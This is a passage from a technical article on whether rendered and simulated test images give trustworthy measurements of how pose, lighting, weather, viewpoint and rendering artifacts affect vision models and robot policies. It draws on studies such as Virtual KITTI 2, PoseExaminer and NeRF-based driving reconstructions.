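| Morning | −2.8 | −6.4 | −0.9 |
| Sunset | −6.8 | −7.5 | −2.5 |
| Overcast | −2.0 | −4.5 | −0.3 |
| Rain | −7.8 | −29.8 | −16.5 |
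| Fog | −45.2 | −72.8 | −79.6 |

The last two columns agree to within 2 points on camera angle but disagree on light and weather. An auditor using the old engine would report that this tracker loses 6 points in morning light, while one using the new engine would report that it loses almost nothing. Both would report that fog is very harmful.

If the two engines depict the same change, the real drop is the same for both, so any difference between their contrasts must come from changes in their rendering gaps. For rain, the contrasts differ by 13.3 points. At least one engine's gap must have changed by 6.65 points or more between dry weather and rain, because two smaller changes couldn't add up to 13.3. The comparison doesn't show which engine's gap changed that much, and both may have.

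The engines may not depict the same rain. Cabon and colleagues warn that the condition changes had "significantly different implementations" and are hard to compare. The old engine may have drawn heavier rain, for example. Programmers decide how "morning" and "rain" look, but a 15-degree camera turn is the same in any software, which may partly explain the close agreement on camera angle.

The tracker's settings also changed along with the engine, because Cabon and colleagues tuned them separately for each pairing of real video and clone. On the real videos, which were identical in both comparisons, average MOTA was 90.1 with one set of settings and 91.5 with the other. The difference was much larger on the forest road video, where the share of cars followed for at least 80 percent of their time was 47.1 percent with one set and 88.2 percent with the other. The change in settings could explain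 some of the disagreement about morning light.

(The rain result for the old engine may contain a misprint as well. The published table has recall falling by only 6.0 points and precision slightly rising, which can't produce a 29.8-point loss of MOTA. The share of cars followed for most of their time fell by 46.7 points, so the recall figure is probably the wrong one.)

The renders in the first two numerical columns are nearly the same, but the newer detector lost almost four times as many points in rain. A rendered test measures the effect of rain on one system with one set of settings, and that effect may change more with the system than with the graphics.

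The study also has evidence that the tuned gap is a poor measure of realism. After tuning, the gap was nearly the same for both engines, at 0.0 points for the old clones and 0.3 for the new ones. But when Cabon and colleagues trained the car detector on each version and tested it on other real videos, it scored 60.6 with the old clones, 71.5 with the new clones and 83.9 with the real originals. By that measure, the new engine removed about half of the old engine's shortfall relative to training on real videos.

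### Turning the camera left

The cleanest comparison in *Virtual KITTI 2* uses SfmLearner, a network that estimates depth, or how far away everything is, from a single image. Cabon and colleagues used a version already trained on real KITTI video and left it unchanged throughout, so neither the tuning problem nor the ambiguity about weather applies when the camera turns. The figures are relative errors, meaning the average mistake as a share of the true distance, so lower is better.

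| View | Scene 01, old engine | Scene 01, new engine | Scene 02, old engine | Scene 02, new engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original view, real video | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| Original view, clone | 0.198 | 0.201 | 0.157 | 0.226 |
| 15° left | 0.296 | 0.188 | 0.192 | 0.207 |
| 15° right | 0.254 | 0.235 | 0.199 | 0.258 |

In scene 01, turning the camera 15 degrees left raised the error by half in the old engine and slightly lowered it in the new one. In scene 02, turns of 15 and 30 degrees also raised the error in the old engine and lowered it in the new one. In scene 01, a turn of 30 degrees left raised the error by almost 80 percent in the old engine and barely changed it in the new one. The contrasts in scene 01 differ by 0.111, so the rendering gap changed by at least 0.055 in one engine or both, which is over a quarter of the error on the unaltered clone. The constant-gap assumption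 therefore fails here for a factor that an auditor might have thought safe. Before the camera turned, the two gaps in scene 01 were 0.011 and 0.014, so an auditor could not have predicted the failure from them.

Scene 02 shows how an unusual reference condition can distort the comparison. The newer engine's clone had more than twice the error of the real video and did worse than the old engine's clone. Relative to that newer clone, morning light, overcast sky, rain and sunset all reduced the error in the new engine, and only fog increased it. In the old engine, all five increased it. Rain is unlikely to make distance easier to judge, so something in the new clone probably raised SfmLearner's error, and the altered versions contained less of it.

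Averages can conceal differences between the real videos and their clones. GANet, a network that estimates distance from two side-by-side cameras, mismatched an average of 16.1 percent of pixels on the real videos and 16.0 percent on the new clones. In individual scenes, its error rate on the clones ranged from 8 percentage points lower than on the real videos to 5 points higher. These differences between scenes would cancel in a contrast that uses the same scenes throughout, but the differences in the SfmLearner results don't, because they arise within a scene when the camera turns.

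### Walkers and dancers

*PoseExaminer* (Liu, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2023) reports all four scores for a change of human pose but doesn't combine them. Liu and colleagues tested networks that estimate the 3D positions of a person's joints from one image. They took ordinary poses from 3DPW, a set of videos of people doing things like walking and sitting, and extreme poses from selected frames of professional dancers. To make the renders, they erased the person from each image, filled in the background, and drew a computer-generated body in the same pose and similar clothes.

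The table gives the average distance between estimated and true joints, in millimetres, for two networks. The last two columns follow from the others.

| Network | Ordinary, real | Ordinary, render | Extreme, real | Extreme, render | Error added by extreme poses, real | Error added, renders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 96.9 | 93.9 | 133.7 | 124.1 | 36.8 | 30.2 |
| PARE | 82.0 | 79.6 | 117.5 | 111.4 | 35.5 | 31.8 |

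SPIN and PARE both made smaller errors on the renders than on the real images, and the gap widened in extreme poses, from 3.0 to 9.6 millimetres for SPIN and from 2.4 to 6.1 millimetres for PARE. Testing on renders therefore underestimates how much extreme poses increase the error, by 18 percent for SPIN and 10 percent for PARE.

Liu and colleagues also report the error after shifting, turning and scaling the estimated skeleton to fit the true one as closely as possible. By this measure, the renders were slightly harder than the real images in ordinary poses and easier in extreme ones. Extreme poses added 21.8 millimetres for both networks on real images, but only 15.8 for SPIN and 17.5 for PARE on renders. These shortfalls are larger, at 28 and 20 percent, even though each gap between real and rendered error is under 5 millimetres. Liu and colleagues conclude from the small gaps that testing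 on renders is worthwhile, which seems fair for their purpose of searching for poses that cause failures. An auditor who wants to know how much harm a pose does would need to allow for shortfalls of this size.

The change could have causes other than rendering, however. The labels on the dance videos are estimates from nine surrounding cameras, and some are wrong even after careful filtering. A wrong label adds to the measured error on the real image but not on the render, because the researchers drew the rendered body from that label. Liu and colleagues say that this widens the gap in extreme poses, and it could account for much of the change. The setting also changes, since the dancers perform in front of a white background and the people in 3DPW don't. Elsewhere, the paper gives a slightly different score for SPIN on the real 3DPW images, 94.1. With that figure, SPIN's gap in ordinary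 poses nearly vanishes and the change becomes 9.4 millimetres instead of 6.6.

Comparing the networks with each other doesn't help much in this case. Extreme poses added 1.3 millimetres more error for SPIN than for PARE on real images, but 1.6 millimetres less on renders. Both differences are so small that it is safest to treat the networks as tied, but an auditor who ranked them by their second difference on renders would have got the order wrong.

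### Patterned tables and gift wrap

The best agreement between real and rendered contrasts comes from robotics. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built simulated versions of two robot-arm setups and tested *policies*, the programs that turn camera images into movements. For two policies, they measured how the success rate changed in reality and in simulation when they altered the background, lighting, table clutter, table surface or camera position.

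A table in an unfamiliar plain colour lowered success by 4 points in reality and 2 in simulation. A patterned table lowered it by 25 points in reality and 24 in simulation. The gap therefore changed by only a point or two. The experiment could not reliably measure changes this small, because even with the 135 trials that the standard versions of the two tasks require, a success rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 4 points. These figures also average over two policies and two tasks, so larger errors in opposite directions may have cancelled. Still, the simulation clearly separated a minor change from a serious one, and it correctly showed that camera position and table surface matter much more than lighting and clutter.

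Li and colleagues then used the simulation to predict how sensitive two policies would be to the robot arm's appearance. Octo-Base never succeeded when the simulated arm had its default surface, but it succeeded 29.3 percent of the time when they recoloured the arm to resemble the real one. RT-1-X was much less sensitive. To check whether this difference came only from the simulator's graphics, they wrapped the real arm in several kinds of gift wrap, and Octo-Base was again more sensitive.

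This is good evidence for a second difference, because the researchers saw the result on renders first and checked it afterwards. It also shows how an artifact can ruin a contrast. With the default arm, Octo-Base scored zero even with the original table, so changing the table could not lower its score.

Li and colleagues repeated their main evaluation in a second simulator, Isaac Sim, and again found that success in simulation tracked success in reality. They compared only overall success rates, not the effects of the separate factors.

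Mirrors should be a harder case, since a renderer has to draw the scene again in the reflection. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) put real mirrors around a real robot arm after finding that simulated ones lowered success. The policy π0.5 fell from 77.5 percent without mirrors to 52.5 percent with one upright mirror and 27.5 percent on a mirrored tabletop. Another policy, FastWAM, fell from 60 percent to 30 and 10 percent in the same conditions. The study describes the overall trend as consistent with simulation, and the drops are large enough to leave little doubt about their direction. But each score comes from only 40 trials, so the 25-point drop has a standard error of roughly 10 points if the trials are independent. A 10-point change in the rendering gap could easily go unnoticed.

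### Renders repainted by a diffusion model

A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, can make a render look more like a photograph. Repasky, Dick and Abbasnejad (2024), in *BLURD*, rendered people in Blender while varying nine factors, including age, race, hair colour, shirt colour, background and camera angle. They then used a diffusion model to repaint each render, with the render and its depth information keeping the contents in place. On a five-point scale of realism, human raters gave the renders 2.42, the repainted versions 3.98, and real photographs of celebrities 4.70.

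Every combination of factor values exists in two styles, which is almost exactly what a comparison of contrasts needs. Repasky and colleagues instead measured how accurately versions of CLIP named each factor, such as hair colour. Repainting the images improved accuracy for nearly all factors. An auditor would have to sort the answers by background to find out whether a dark background hurts recognition equally in both styles.

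The paper comes closest to a contrast in its breakdown of mistakes about race. On the plain renders, CLIP often labelled people of every other race as Caucasian. The repainted images reduced this tendency, although many models still confused Caucasian and Hispanic faces. The difference between the two styles therefore depends on the race depicted, and an auditor who compared accuracy across races using only the plain renders would attribute to CLIP a bias that was partly due to the rendering.

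Or the repainting may have hidden some of the bias. The diffusion model learned from captioned pictures and may exaggerate the features associated with a word like "Hispanic", which would make the faces easier for CLIP to label. It also sometimes changes the contents of the picture. In versions with weaker constraints, the colours of the shirt, hair and background ran into one another. Only matching photographs could show which style gives the more accurate contrast.

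*BLURD* is also relevant to the earlier result that a new background shifts different animals' embeddings in much the same direction. Repasky and colleagues made a similar measurement for all their factors and found very high agreement on plain renders but noticeably lower agreement on the repainted images. They suggest that such results are hard to carry over to realistic pictures because 3D rendering is so consistent. Some of the decline may be noise, since the diffusion model varies details that the renderer would have held fixed.

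### When simulators disagree

Engineers who test driving software have compared simulators for years, usually by checking whether a failure in one also occurs in another. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) took 400 critical scenarios for a pedestrian-detection system from one industrial simulator, Pro-SiVIC, and replayed them in another, PreScan. In 195 of them, the detection results differed by more than 3.5 seconds on a measure where 4 seconds means the system missed the pedestrian or the pedestrian stayed far away. The distances between car and pedestrian mostly agreed, so many of the discrepancies probably came from what the sensor detected rather than how the car and pedestrian moved.

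Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested lane-keeping systems on the same roads in three simulators. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same system stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. When they searched for failures in a single simulator, only 47 percent of those they found occurred in all three. When they searched in two simulators at once and favoured roads on which the two agreed, the figure rose to 70 percent.

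Searching for failures makes the simulators disagree more than they would on ordinary roads, because the search also picks out roads that fail only through a quirk of the software. Differing verdicts also don't disprove a constant gap. If one simulator makes every road harder by the same amount, the verdicts will often differ while the contrast between sharp and gentle bends stays the same. To check the contrast, Sorokin and colleagues would need to compare failure rates at each degree of curvature. Requiring simulators to agree doesn't rule out artifacts either, because the simulators may share one.

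Some newer simulators replace conventional graphics with a *world model*, a network that generates video of what would happen next. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared real success rates with those predicted by Google's Veo video model, separately for new backgrounds, distracting objects and unfamiliar objects to handle. The two correlated strongly across policies, especially for backgrounds and distractions. With unfamiliar objects, all the policies did badly, so their success rates differed little. But the gap between real and predicted rates can vary even when the correlation is high. Real success rates of 80, 60 and 40 percent correlate perfectly with predictions of 60, 50 and 40, yet the gap shrinks from 20 points to zero.

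*WorldFailBench* (2026) comes closest to testing the constant-gap assumption directly. For its simulated tasks, it takes two nearby conditions where a robot policy's success rate drops from one to the other in a conventional simulator, then checks whether a world model reproduces the direction and size of the drop. In one example, moving a basket made success collapse in the simulator, but the world model still predicted high success. This design, which compares one contrast in two renderers, would work equally well for image classifiers.

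An auditor who uses this design should choose the pairs with one set of runs and measure the drops with another. Otherwise, regression to the mean would make even a perfect rendered copy appear to understate the drops.

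## How artifacts change with pose, lighting and background

When two renderers give different drops in accuracy, the scores don't show which renderer is wrong or why. The error usually comes from one step of making the image, such as scanning the object, simulating the light, or placing the object against a background. An auditor who knows which step goes wrong at which factor values can guess which within-render contrasts are biased and in which direction.

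An artifact that lowers accuracy more at the hard factor value than at the reference condition exaggerates the drop, and one that does the reverse hides part of it. A renderer can also hide a drop by leaving out something that makes the real scene hard, such as raindrops on the lens.

The contrast between conditions should include difficulty that real photographs share. A photograph of an unlit room is dark too, so if a model fails because too little of the object is visible, the failure isn't a rendering artifact.

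### Undersides, holes and steep angles

Many of the 3D objects in rendered tests are scans of real things. In *photogrammetry*, someone photographs an object from many sides, and software reconstructs its shape and applies the photographs to its surface. The photographs rarely show the underside because the object has to stand on something, so the software leaves a hole there or an artist fills it with a guess. Hand-modeled objects have a similar problem because artists rarely finish the underside of, say, a sofa made for a video game. These flaws are hidden when the sofa is rendered upright from the front, but become visible when it is toppled.

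Sudhakar, Hanzelka and colleagues worked with professional artists who repair scans, and their paper, *Exploring the Sim2Real Gap using Digital Twins*, lists the usual faults. Holes appear where the photographs lack coverage and where a surface is shiny, black or featureless. Blurry photographs smear the surface image, and errors in the estimated camera positions make details appear twice. Too few photographs leave the surface bumpy. Each fault stays in one place on the object, so turning the object reveals or hides it. The faults exaggerate the drop at other angles if the auditor's reference view is the side that the scan recorded best, and hide some of the drop if that view includes a smeared label.

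When *CADSplat* (2026) cut the number of photographs of each object to three, the overlap between the reconstructed and true outlines fell only from 0.942 to 0.929, but a measure of visible difference from the real surface rose 2.7-fold. The method starts from an existing 3D model of the object, which helps keep the shape stable, so an ordinary scan might lose its shape as well. The damage also varied between objects. A hammer, most of which is visible in a single photograph, looked as good with eight photographs as with all of them, while bulkier objects got noticeably worse. Comparing the drops of two objects therefore won't reliably cancel this kind of artifact.

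Rendered surfaces blur at steep viewing angles, partly as they would in a photograph. If a camera looks across a tabletop at 80 degrees from the perpendicular, the surface appears squashed to about a sixth of its length in one direction, and a photograph loses fine detail in that direction. To prevent flicker, rendering software replaces the surface image with a smaller copy. The simplest method picks a copy small enough for the squashed direction and uses it for both, so detail from left to right also becomes about six times coarser, which doesn't happen in a photograph. Anisotropic filtering, a common setting, largely fixes this. Without it, a test of low camera angles exaggerates the drop in performance.

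### Scenes rebuilt from photographs

Some simulators rebuild a whole scene from photographs. A *neural radiance field*, or NeRF, is a network that learns the colour and density at every point of one scene, so that software can compute the view from a new camera position. *Gaussian splatting* represents the scene as a huge number of soft coloured blobs. Both can look very realistic near the original camera positions, but the photographs provide less information about views further away. *GeoDrive* (2025) attributes the resulting errors to surfaces photographed from few positions, edges where one object hides another, and areas with little texture. When the photographs come from a car driving down a street, they are all taken along one path, and the artifacts grow as the virtual camera moves away from it.

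In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) rebuilt recorded drives and moved the virtual vehicle one or two metres sideways. They then ran three detectors, which are networks that find objects such as cars and pedestrians and estimate their 3D positions. They scored the detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed objects and false alarms.

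| Images | FCOS3D | PETR | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, recorded path | 30.9 | 35.5 | 35.6 |
| Renders, recorded path | 23.3 | 27.5 | 32.3 |
| Renders, 1 m to the side | 19.9 | 25.4 | 29.6 |
| Renders, 2 m to the side | 16.5 | 22.2 | 26.9 |

The researchers had fine-tuned these detectors on photographs altered to look like NeRF renders. Without that fine-tuning, FCOS3D scored 32.2 on photographs and 13.5 on renders, even when the renders followed the recorded path.

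Shifting the viewpoint by two metres lowered the scores by 5 to 7 points, but nobody took photographs from the shifted positions, so the drop on real images is unknown. Lindström and colleagues point out that a shift can put one car partly behind another or produce a view that is rare in the training data. They couldn't fully separate these effects from the artifacts.

The results for MapTRv2, a network that draws lane lines and road edges, suggest that unfamiliar views matter a good deal. Its score fell by a third, from 59.2 to 39.6, when the vehicle moved two metres. BEVFormer, which has a fairly similar design, lost only a sixth of its score under the same shift. When the shift left the vehicle straddling the road edge, MapTRv2 still drew the edge beside it, as though the vehicle were in its lane. This error looks like a shortcut learned from ordinary driving, although artifacts in the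 painted lines could also have contributed.

Turning the cameras by 90 degrees lowered the score of a version of MapTRv2 from 56.0 to 6.8, though the renders didn't look noticeably worse to the researchers. After they added rotated renders to its training, it scored 35.6 at that angle, so the renders contained enough information for a much better result than 6.8. The extra training could have taught the network to cope with the unusual view, the artifacts, or both.

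Because the real photographs were missing, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) used a conventional driving simulator, CARLA, in place of the real world in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*. They recorded each drive with six cameras in SUV positions and six in small-car positions, which were 50 centimetres lower and closer together. They built a neural reconstruction from the SUV images alone and rendered it from both sets of positions. They trained six detectors separately on each of the four kinds of image and tested each on images of the same kind. The table, calculated from their scores, gives the drop in mAP from the SUV positions to the small-car positions.

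| Detector | Drop on simulator images | Drop on reconstructed images | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 5.5 | 4.1 | −1.4 |
| PETR | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| StreamPETR | 4.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| BEVDet | 2.3 | −0.1 | −2.4 |
| BEVFormer-S | 2.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| BEVFormer | 2.2 | 6.5 | 4.3 |

On average, reconstruction lowered the scores by 4.7 points at the original positions and 5.6 at the new ones, so the reconstructed images overstate the average drop by about a quarter. The errors for individual detectors are much larger. BEVFormer and BEVDet lose almost the same amount on the simulator images, but on the reconstructed images BEVFormer's drop nearly triples and BEVDet's disappears, so BEVFormer appears to lose 6.6 points more. Embacher and colleagues report one score for each combination, so chance in training could explain changes of a point or two. The detectors were also trained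 on the artifacts that appeared in testing, and a detector trained only on photographs would probably be affected more.

Real photographs from new positions exist where several cars have driven down the same street. Han, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark*, collected such drives, along with recordings from vehicles with cameras facing several ways. They rebuilt each scene from some of the images and compared the renders with others. They measured the similarity between the features that DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, computed for each render and for the matching photograph, with 1 meaning identical features. Averaged over nine reconstruction methods, the similarity fell from 0.65 near the captured views to 0.58 in another lane, from 0.72 to 0.62 for cameras facing a new direction, and from 0.64 to 0.41 when both position and direction changed.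 Trees became blurred, distant buildings went missing and parts of the sky turned black.

Lighting also differs between drives, which could account for some of this. Han and colleagues chose drives with similar lighting, but the score of a method that models each photograph's lighting still fell from 0.71 to 0.64 in another lane and from 0.74 to 0.50 with both changes. They masked out anything that might move, so the results provide little evidence about cars and pedestrians.

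Newer methods slow the growth of these errors without stopping it. Researchers usually measure the errors with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of two sets of images are more alike. *DriveSplat* (2025) reports FIDs of 35.8, 50.0 and 149.3 at one, two and five metres from the path. It clearly beats four other methods at two metres, but the best of them nearly matches it at five. In *S2D* (2026), one method's FID rises from 75.0 at two metres to 96.7 at three, while the FID for StreetCrafter, which uses a video generator trained on driving scenes, rises from 57.4 to 66.4. *ReconDreamer#* (2026) reports an FID of 12.8 on the recorded path, 52.7 at two metres and 63.8 at three.

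These FID figures reflect differences in image content as well as artifacts. As *FlexDrive* (2025) notes, images from another lane have different contents from images on the path, so FID would rise even if the renders were perfect. FID is still useful as a warning, because Lindström and colleagues found that detections on renders and photographs agreed less when it was higher.

A detector gives a more direct measure. *ReconDreamer++* (2025) describes a test that projects the known 3D position of each vehicle into the shifted view and measures how much the nearest detected box overlaps it. At a six-metre shift, *ReconDreamer#* raised the average overlap from 0.489 to 0.532. The vehicles and viewpoint are the same, so the difference must come from the rendering. It is unknown how much of the remaining shortfall also comes from the rendering.

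Such tests can also penalise a detector for correct detections. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) shifted the cameras by one to three metres in a reconstructed street and found that the rendered traffic signs no longer lined up with their true positions, with larger shifts producing larger errors. A detector that boxes the sign where the renderer drew it may then score lower because the label is somewhere else.

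The method in *MADrive* (2025) reproduces the recorded frames less precisely than its competitors but degrades less away from the recorded views, where the competitors' cars tend to fall apart. It may therefore give a more accurate contrast between conditions. Errors also vary within an image. With the method in *EVolSplat4D* (2026), a three-metre shift degrades the distant background but leaves nearby lane markings clear, so it might affect a test of lane detection less than a test of distant traffic.

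### Dark rooms, bright lamps and shiny metal

Blender can compute a pixel's brightness by *path tracing*, which follows random paths of light from the camera into the scene and averages the light they carry. In a bright room, most paths soon reach a light source. In a dark room with one small lamp, few do, so neighbouring pixels differ by chance and the image looks speckled. Suppose the software follows 256 paths per pixel, and every path that reaches the lamp contributes the same amount of light. The random error is about 6 percent of the pixel's brightness if half the paths reach the lamp, and about 62 percent if one in a hundred does. Halving either error takes four times as many paths. Many programs smooth the speckle away instead, which can also remove real detail.

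Rendering a dark scene with too few light paths produces speckle, which will probably exaggerate the drop in score. A perfectly clean render may hide part of the drop, because real photographs taken in the dark are also noisy when the sensor collects little light. Rendering the scene again with many more paths shows how much of the low score came from speckle, but not how sensor noise would have affected it.

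Game engines have to draw many images a second, so they approximate. A common method computes shadows from a low-resolution picture of the scene taken from the light's position. When the sun is low, each pixel of that picture covers a long strip of ground, so the edges of shadows look jagged. Another shortcut reflects only what is already on the screen, so a chrome kettle can't show the window behind the camera. Neither shortcut has much effect on a matte object at noon, so a test of evening light that uses noon as its reference can underestimate the rendering gap.

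When the light gets brighter, a photographer's camera shortens its exposure, but a virtual camera with a fixed exposure lets more of the object turn blank white, so the test exaggerates the harm. This may partly explain the overexposed backs of objects in NVD. The panoramas that light many rendered scenes can also misrepresent bright light. In an ordinary photograph, the sun and a sheet of white paper can both reach the maximum pixel value, so an object lit by such a panorama casts hardly any shadow. An overcast panorama loses much less brightness, so comparing cloudy and sunny scenes hides some of the difficulty of direct sun. Sudhakar and colleagues avoided this by combining several exposures into one panorama that records the true brightness.

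Shiny objects combine several of these problems. A scan tends to record a reflection as part of the object's surface color. The highlight on a real steel hammer depends on where the lamp and camera are, so it shifts across the surface as the hammer turns. In the scan, the highlight is fixed to the surface, so it turns with the hammer and stays the same when the lamp moves or the room changes. The render may therefore be accurate in the pose and lighting of the original scan but less accurate in others.

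Leclerc and colleagues found signs of this when they compared renders with photographs. They used a real studio room, a 3D model of the room, and objects for which they had scans or other 3D models. For each object, they chose five renders that ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified. They used a phone app to arrange the real object as it appeared in each render, then photographed it. In 85 percent of cases, the classifier was either right on both images or wrong on both. Objects with simpler, non-metallic materials, such as the bowl, the mug and the sandal, tended to match more reliably than metallic ones, such as the hammer and the drill, even though the researchers had adjusted the shininess of the scanned objects by hand.

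Ten scenes per object is a small sample, and Leclerc and colleagues say that confirming the role of materials would take a more comprehensive study. But the physical explanation makes the pattern believable. The experiment doesn't show the direction of the bias. Finding it would require sorting the mismatches by pose or lighting.

### Objects that don't belong to their background

A real mug blocks the light where it touches a table, leaving a thin dark line called a contact shadow. If the auditor places a 3D mug in front of a panorama, there is no surface for a shadow to fall on, so the mug seems to float. The missing shadow is an artifact on a pavement but accurate against a clear sky, since a mug in the air would cast no visible shadow. This could help explain why ResNet-18 recognised the mug more easily against skies than in city scenes, along with the clutter that Leclerc and colleagues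 suggest. The auditor could easily check this by adding an invisible floor that catches shadows.

Lighting can also reveal that an object was added to the scene. If the software lights every object with the same lamp, an object looks natural in a studio but pasted on at sunset. Using the panorama to light the object solves most of this problem.

The background's resolution depends on the zoom. A panorama 4,096 pixels wide covers a full circle, so a camera with a 50-degree field of view captures about 570 of those pixels across the image, more than enough for a classifier that takes images 224 pixels wide. When the auditor zooms in to 10 degrees, only about 114 pixels remain, so the background becomes blurred while the 3D object stays sharp. A real lens can also blur a background, but the amount depends on distance and focus. The artificial blur may make the object easier to pick out and so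 hide some of the harm a cluttered background does to classification.

Simulated weather can make a scene too easy or too hard. Simple fog fades each pixel towards grey according to its distance, while real fog is patchy and puts halos around headlamps, and real rain brings spray and a shiny road. Leaving these effects out makes the scene easier, but a programmer can also make the fog too thick. The two versions of Virtual KITTI give conflicting results for rain, which shows how much such choices can matter. Reconstructed scenes also retain their original light, so if an auditor adds fog to a street recorded in sunshine, the sharp shadows remain. *DriveEnv-NeRF* (2024) notes that radiance fields also have trouble when the source photographs vary in weather or lighting. Lindström and colleagues left out night scenes and heavy rain because no neural renderer for driving data could then handle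 lens flare and water spray.

### Renders made worse on purpose

An auditor can find out how much an artifact matters by adding more of it. In *Evaluating synthetic digital twin data quality*, a master's thesis at Aalborg University, Hansen and Whitehead (2025) did this with YOLOv11, a detector they trained on photographs of cans, bottles and glasses. They built similar scenes in the Unity game engine and lowered the quality of the lighting, surface textures or 3D shapes, or all three at once. Each setting had 201 images.

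On a lenient version of mAP that accepts roughly placed boxes, the detector scored 90 on photographs and averaged 41 on the renders that most resembled them. Deliberately degrading the renders made little difference compared with that gap. Of 18 degraded sets, only three scored significantly below the best-quality set. Two had the most heavily simplified shapes, under a method that simplified detailed objects more, and the third had everything at its worst. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 18 comparisons, and none of the three would pass a strict correction for multiple comparisons. But a real effect is likely, because the three are among the most severely damaged sets.

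The other results are weak evidence that quality doesn't matter. Each set contained different random scenes, so some sets were harder than others by chance. Rendering the same scenes at each quality would have removed much of that noise. The high, medium and low lighting settings also looked almost identical. Path tracing produced visibly darker images with sharper shadows, but Hansen and Whitehead didn't test the detector on them.

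Hansen and Whitehead's results for single classes show how averages can hide opposite effects. Tin cans became much harder to detect once the surface images had a quarter of their original resolution, presumably because the printing on a can helps to identify it. Wine glasses became easier to detect as the resolution fell, until it reached a sixteenth of the original. The glass has no surface image to blur, so the researchers suggest that the plainer surroundings helped. A renderer that blurs surfaces more at some factor value could therefore exaggerate a drop in detection for cans and hide one for glasses. The samples are small, and detection of some other classes rose and fell with no clear pattern.

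(Their scene also had an artifact that they hadn't planned. Overlapping transparent objects could make one another disappear from the image while their labels remained, so the detector would have lost marks for missing things that weren't there. They removed a glass table for this reason.)

In a more controlled experiment in the opposite direction, Sudhakar and colleagues trained detectors on renders of household objects and tested them on photographs of the same kinds of object on the same table under the same lights. Detectors trained on clean renders averaged 81.9 mAP. The bumpiest surfaces lowered this to 65.7, the two stronger levels of blur to about 70, and harsh light from a different place to 72.9. Holes lowered the score by at most about 3 points, and dimming the light to a tenth lowered it by less than 1. The researchers cut the holes in flat, plain areas, which had little detail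 to remove.

An auditor can't use these figures to work out how many points the same fault would lower the score of a model trained on photographs. Hansen and Whitehead's detector scored 45 on photographs after extra training on their best renders, and 23 after extra training on their worst. That difference was much greater than any they found by testing the original detector on damaged images.

The results for individual objects still show how unevenly one artifact can affect different objects. More than half of the average loss from the harsh light came from one object, a box of pudding mix, whose score fell from 83.8 to 4.8. The strongest blur lowered the score of a box of crackers from 92.2 to 21.4 but left the mug's almost unchanged, and the bumpiest surface lowered the pitcher's score from 90.4 to 4.7 but slightly raised the mustard bottle's.

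## Human observers and models trained on renders as controls

When an artifact lowers a model's score more from above than from the front, the auditor can show the same renders to another viewer and measure how much that viewer's score drops. The auditor then subtracts this *control viewer's* drop from the audited model's drop to get a second difference. As with two models, growth in the rendering gap cancels if it is equal for both viewers. The control can be a person, a network trained on renders, or another network trained on photographs.

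In an invented example, a model scores 35 points lower on renders of the top view than on renders of the front view. The table divides this loss by cause, assuming the effects add up, and shows how many points each of three possible controls would lose to each cause.

| Cause of the drop | Audited model | Person | Network trained on renders | Another network trained on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
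| Top view hides part of the object | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shortcut learned from photographs | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Weakness of the audited model alone | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Artifact that hurts people and networks | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Artifact that hurts only networks | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total drop on renders | 35 | 15 | 10 | 31 |
| Audited model's drop minus this one | | 20 | 25 | 4 |

Photographs have no rendering artifacts, so the audited model would lose 22 points on them. Ten of those are unavoidable because the top view hides part of the object, which leaves 12 points of real weakness. Subtracting the person's drop gives an estimate of 20 points, which is too high because one of the artifacts doesn't affect people. Subtracting the other photograph-trained network's drop gives 4, which is too low because both networks learned the same shortcut.

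Subtracting the drop of the network trained on renders gives an estimate of 25 points, the worst of the three. That network learned from images with the same artifacts and handles them well, so the subtraction removes none of the harm they do to the audited model. The network's 10-point drop is more useful on its own. It can't come from unfamiliarity with renders, so something else must make the top view harder.

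### Objects in unusual poses

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 networks on renders of 17 objects, including a forklift, a cannon and a hammerhead shark. They had started with about 30 objects and dropped those that ResNet-50 recognised less than 90 percent of the time within 10 degrees of upright. They turned each object about three axes in steps of two degrees, against two natural backgrounds and a plain grey one. The networks' accuracy was between 14.5 and 45.5 percentage points lower on the other poses than on those within 10 degrees of upright, with an average drop of 29.5 points.

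Some of this loss is unavoidable. A jeep seen from below could be almost any car, and a hammerhead shark with its head hidden looks like other sharks. But the best network, a version of EfficientNet trained on about 300 million images, also mistook a cannon turned by 90 degrees for a harp or a guillotine. Abbas and Deny judged by eye which mistakes a person would make but didn't test people, so their results can't show how much of the 14.5-point loss people would share. They called for a proper human benchmark.

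The images also contain an artifact that depends on pose, because the background stays upright while the object turns. An overturned truck, for example, appears in front of an ordinary road. Replacing the natural backgrounds with grey raised the best networks' scores on rotated objects but lowered most of the others'. A person would notice that the truck looked odd but probably still recognise it, so subtracting the drop in human scores would not remove the harm this mismatch does to a network.

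Abbas and Deny also tested the networks on frames from videos that people took while walking around objects such as benches and toasters. The networks averaged 5.2 points lower on these frames than on photographs showing mostly ordinary views. This drop is much smaller than the one on renders, but the objects were different and presumably stayed upright, so it is weak evidence that the renders exaggerate the harm.

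### Recognising an object in 40 milliseconds

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas, Deny and colleagues (2024) collected human scores on a new set of renders. The renders showed 51 objects from different ImageNet categories, without backgrounds. The researchers left out objects that look alike from every side, such as balls, and objects with no clear upright pose, such as pens. They kept only objects that EfficientNet recognised when upright.

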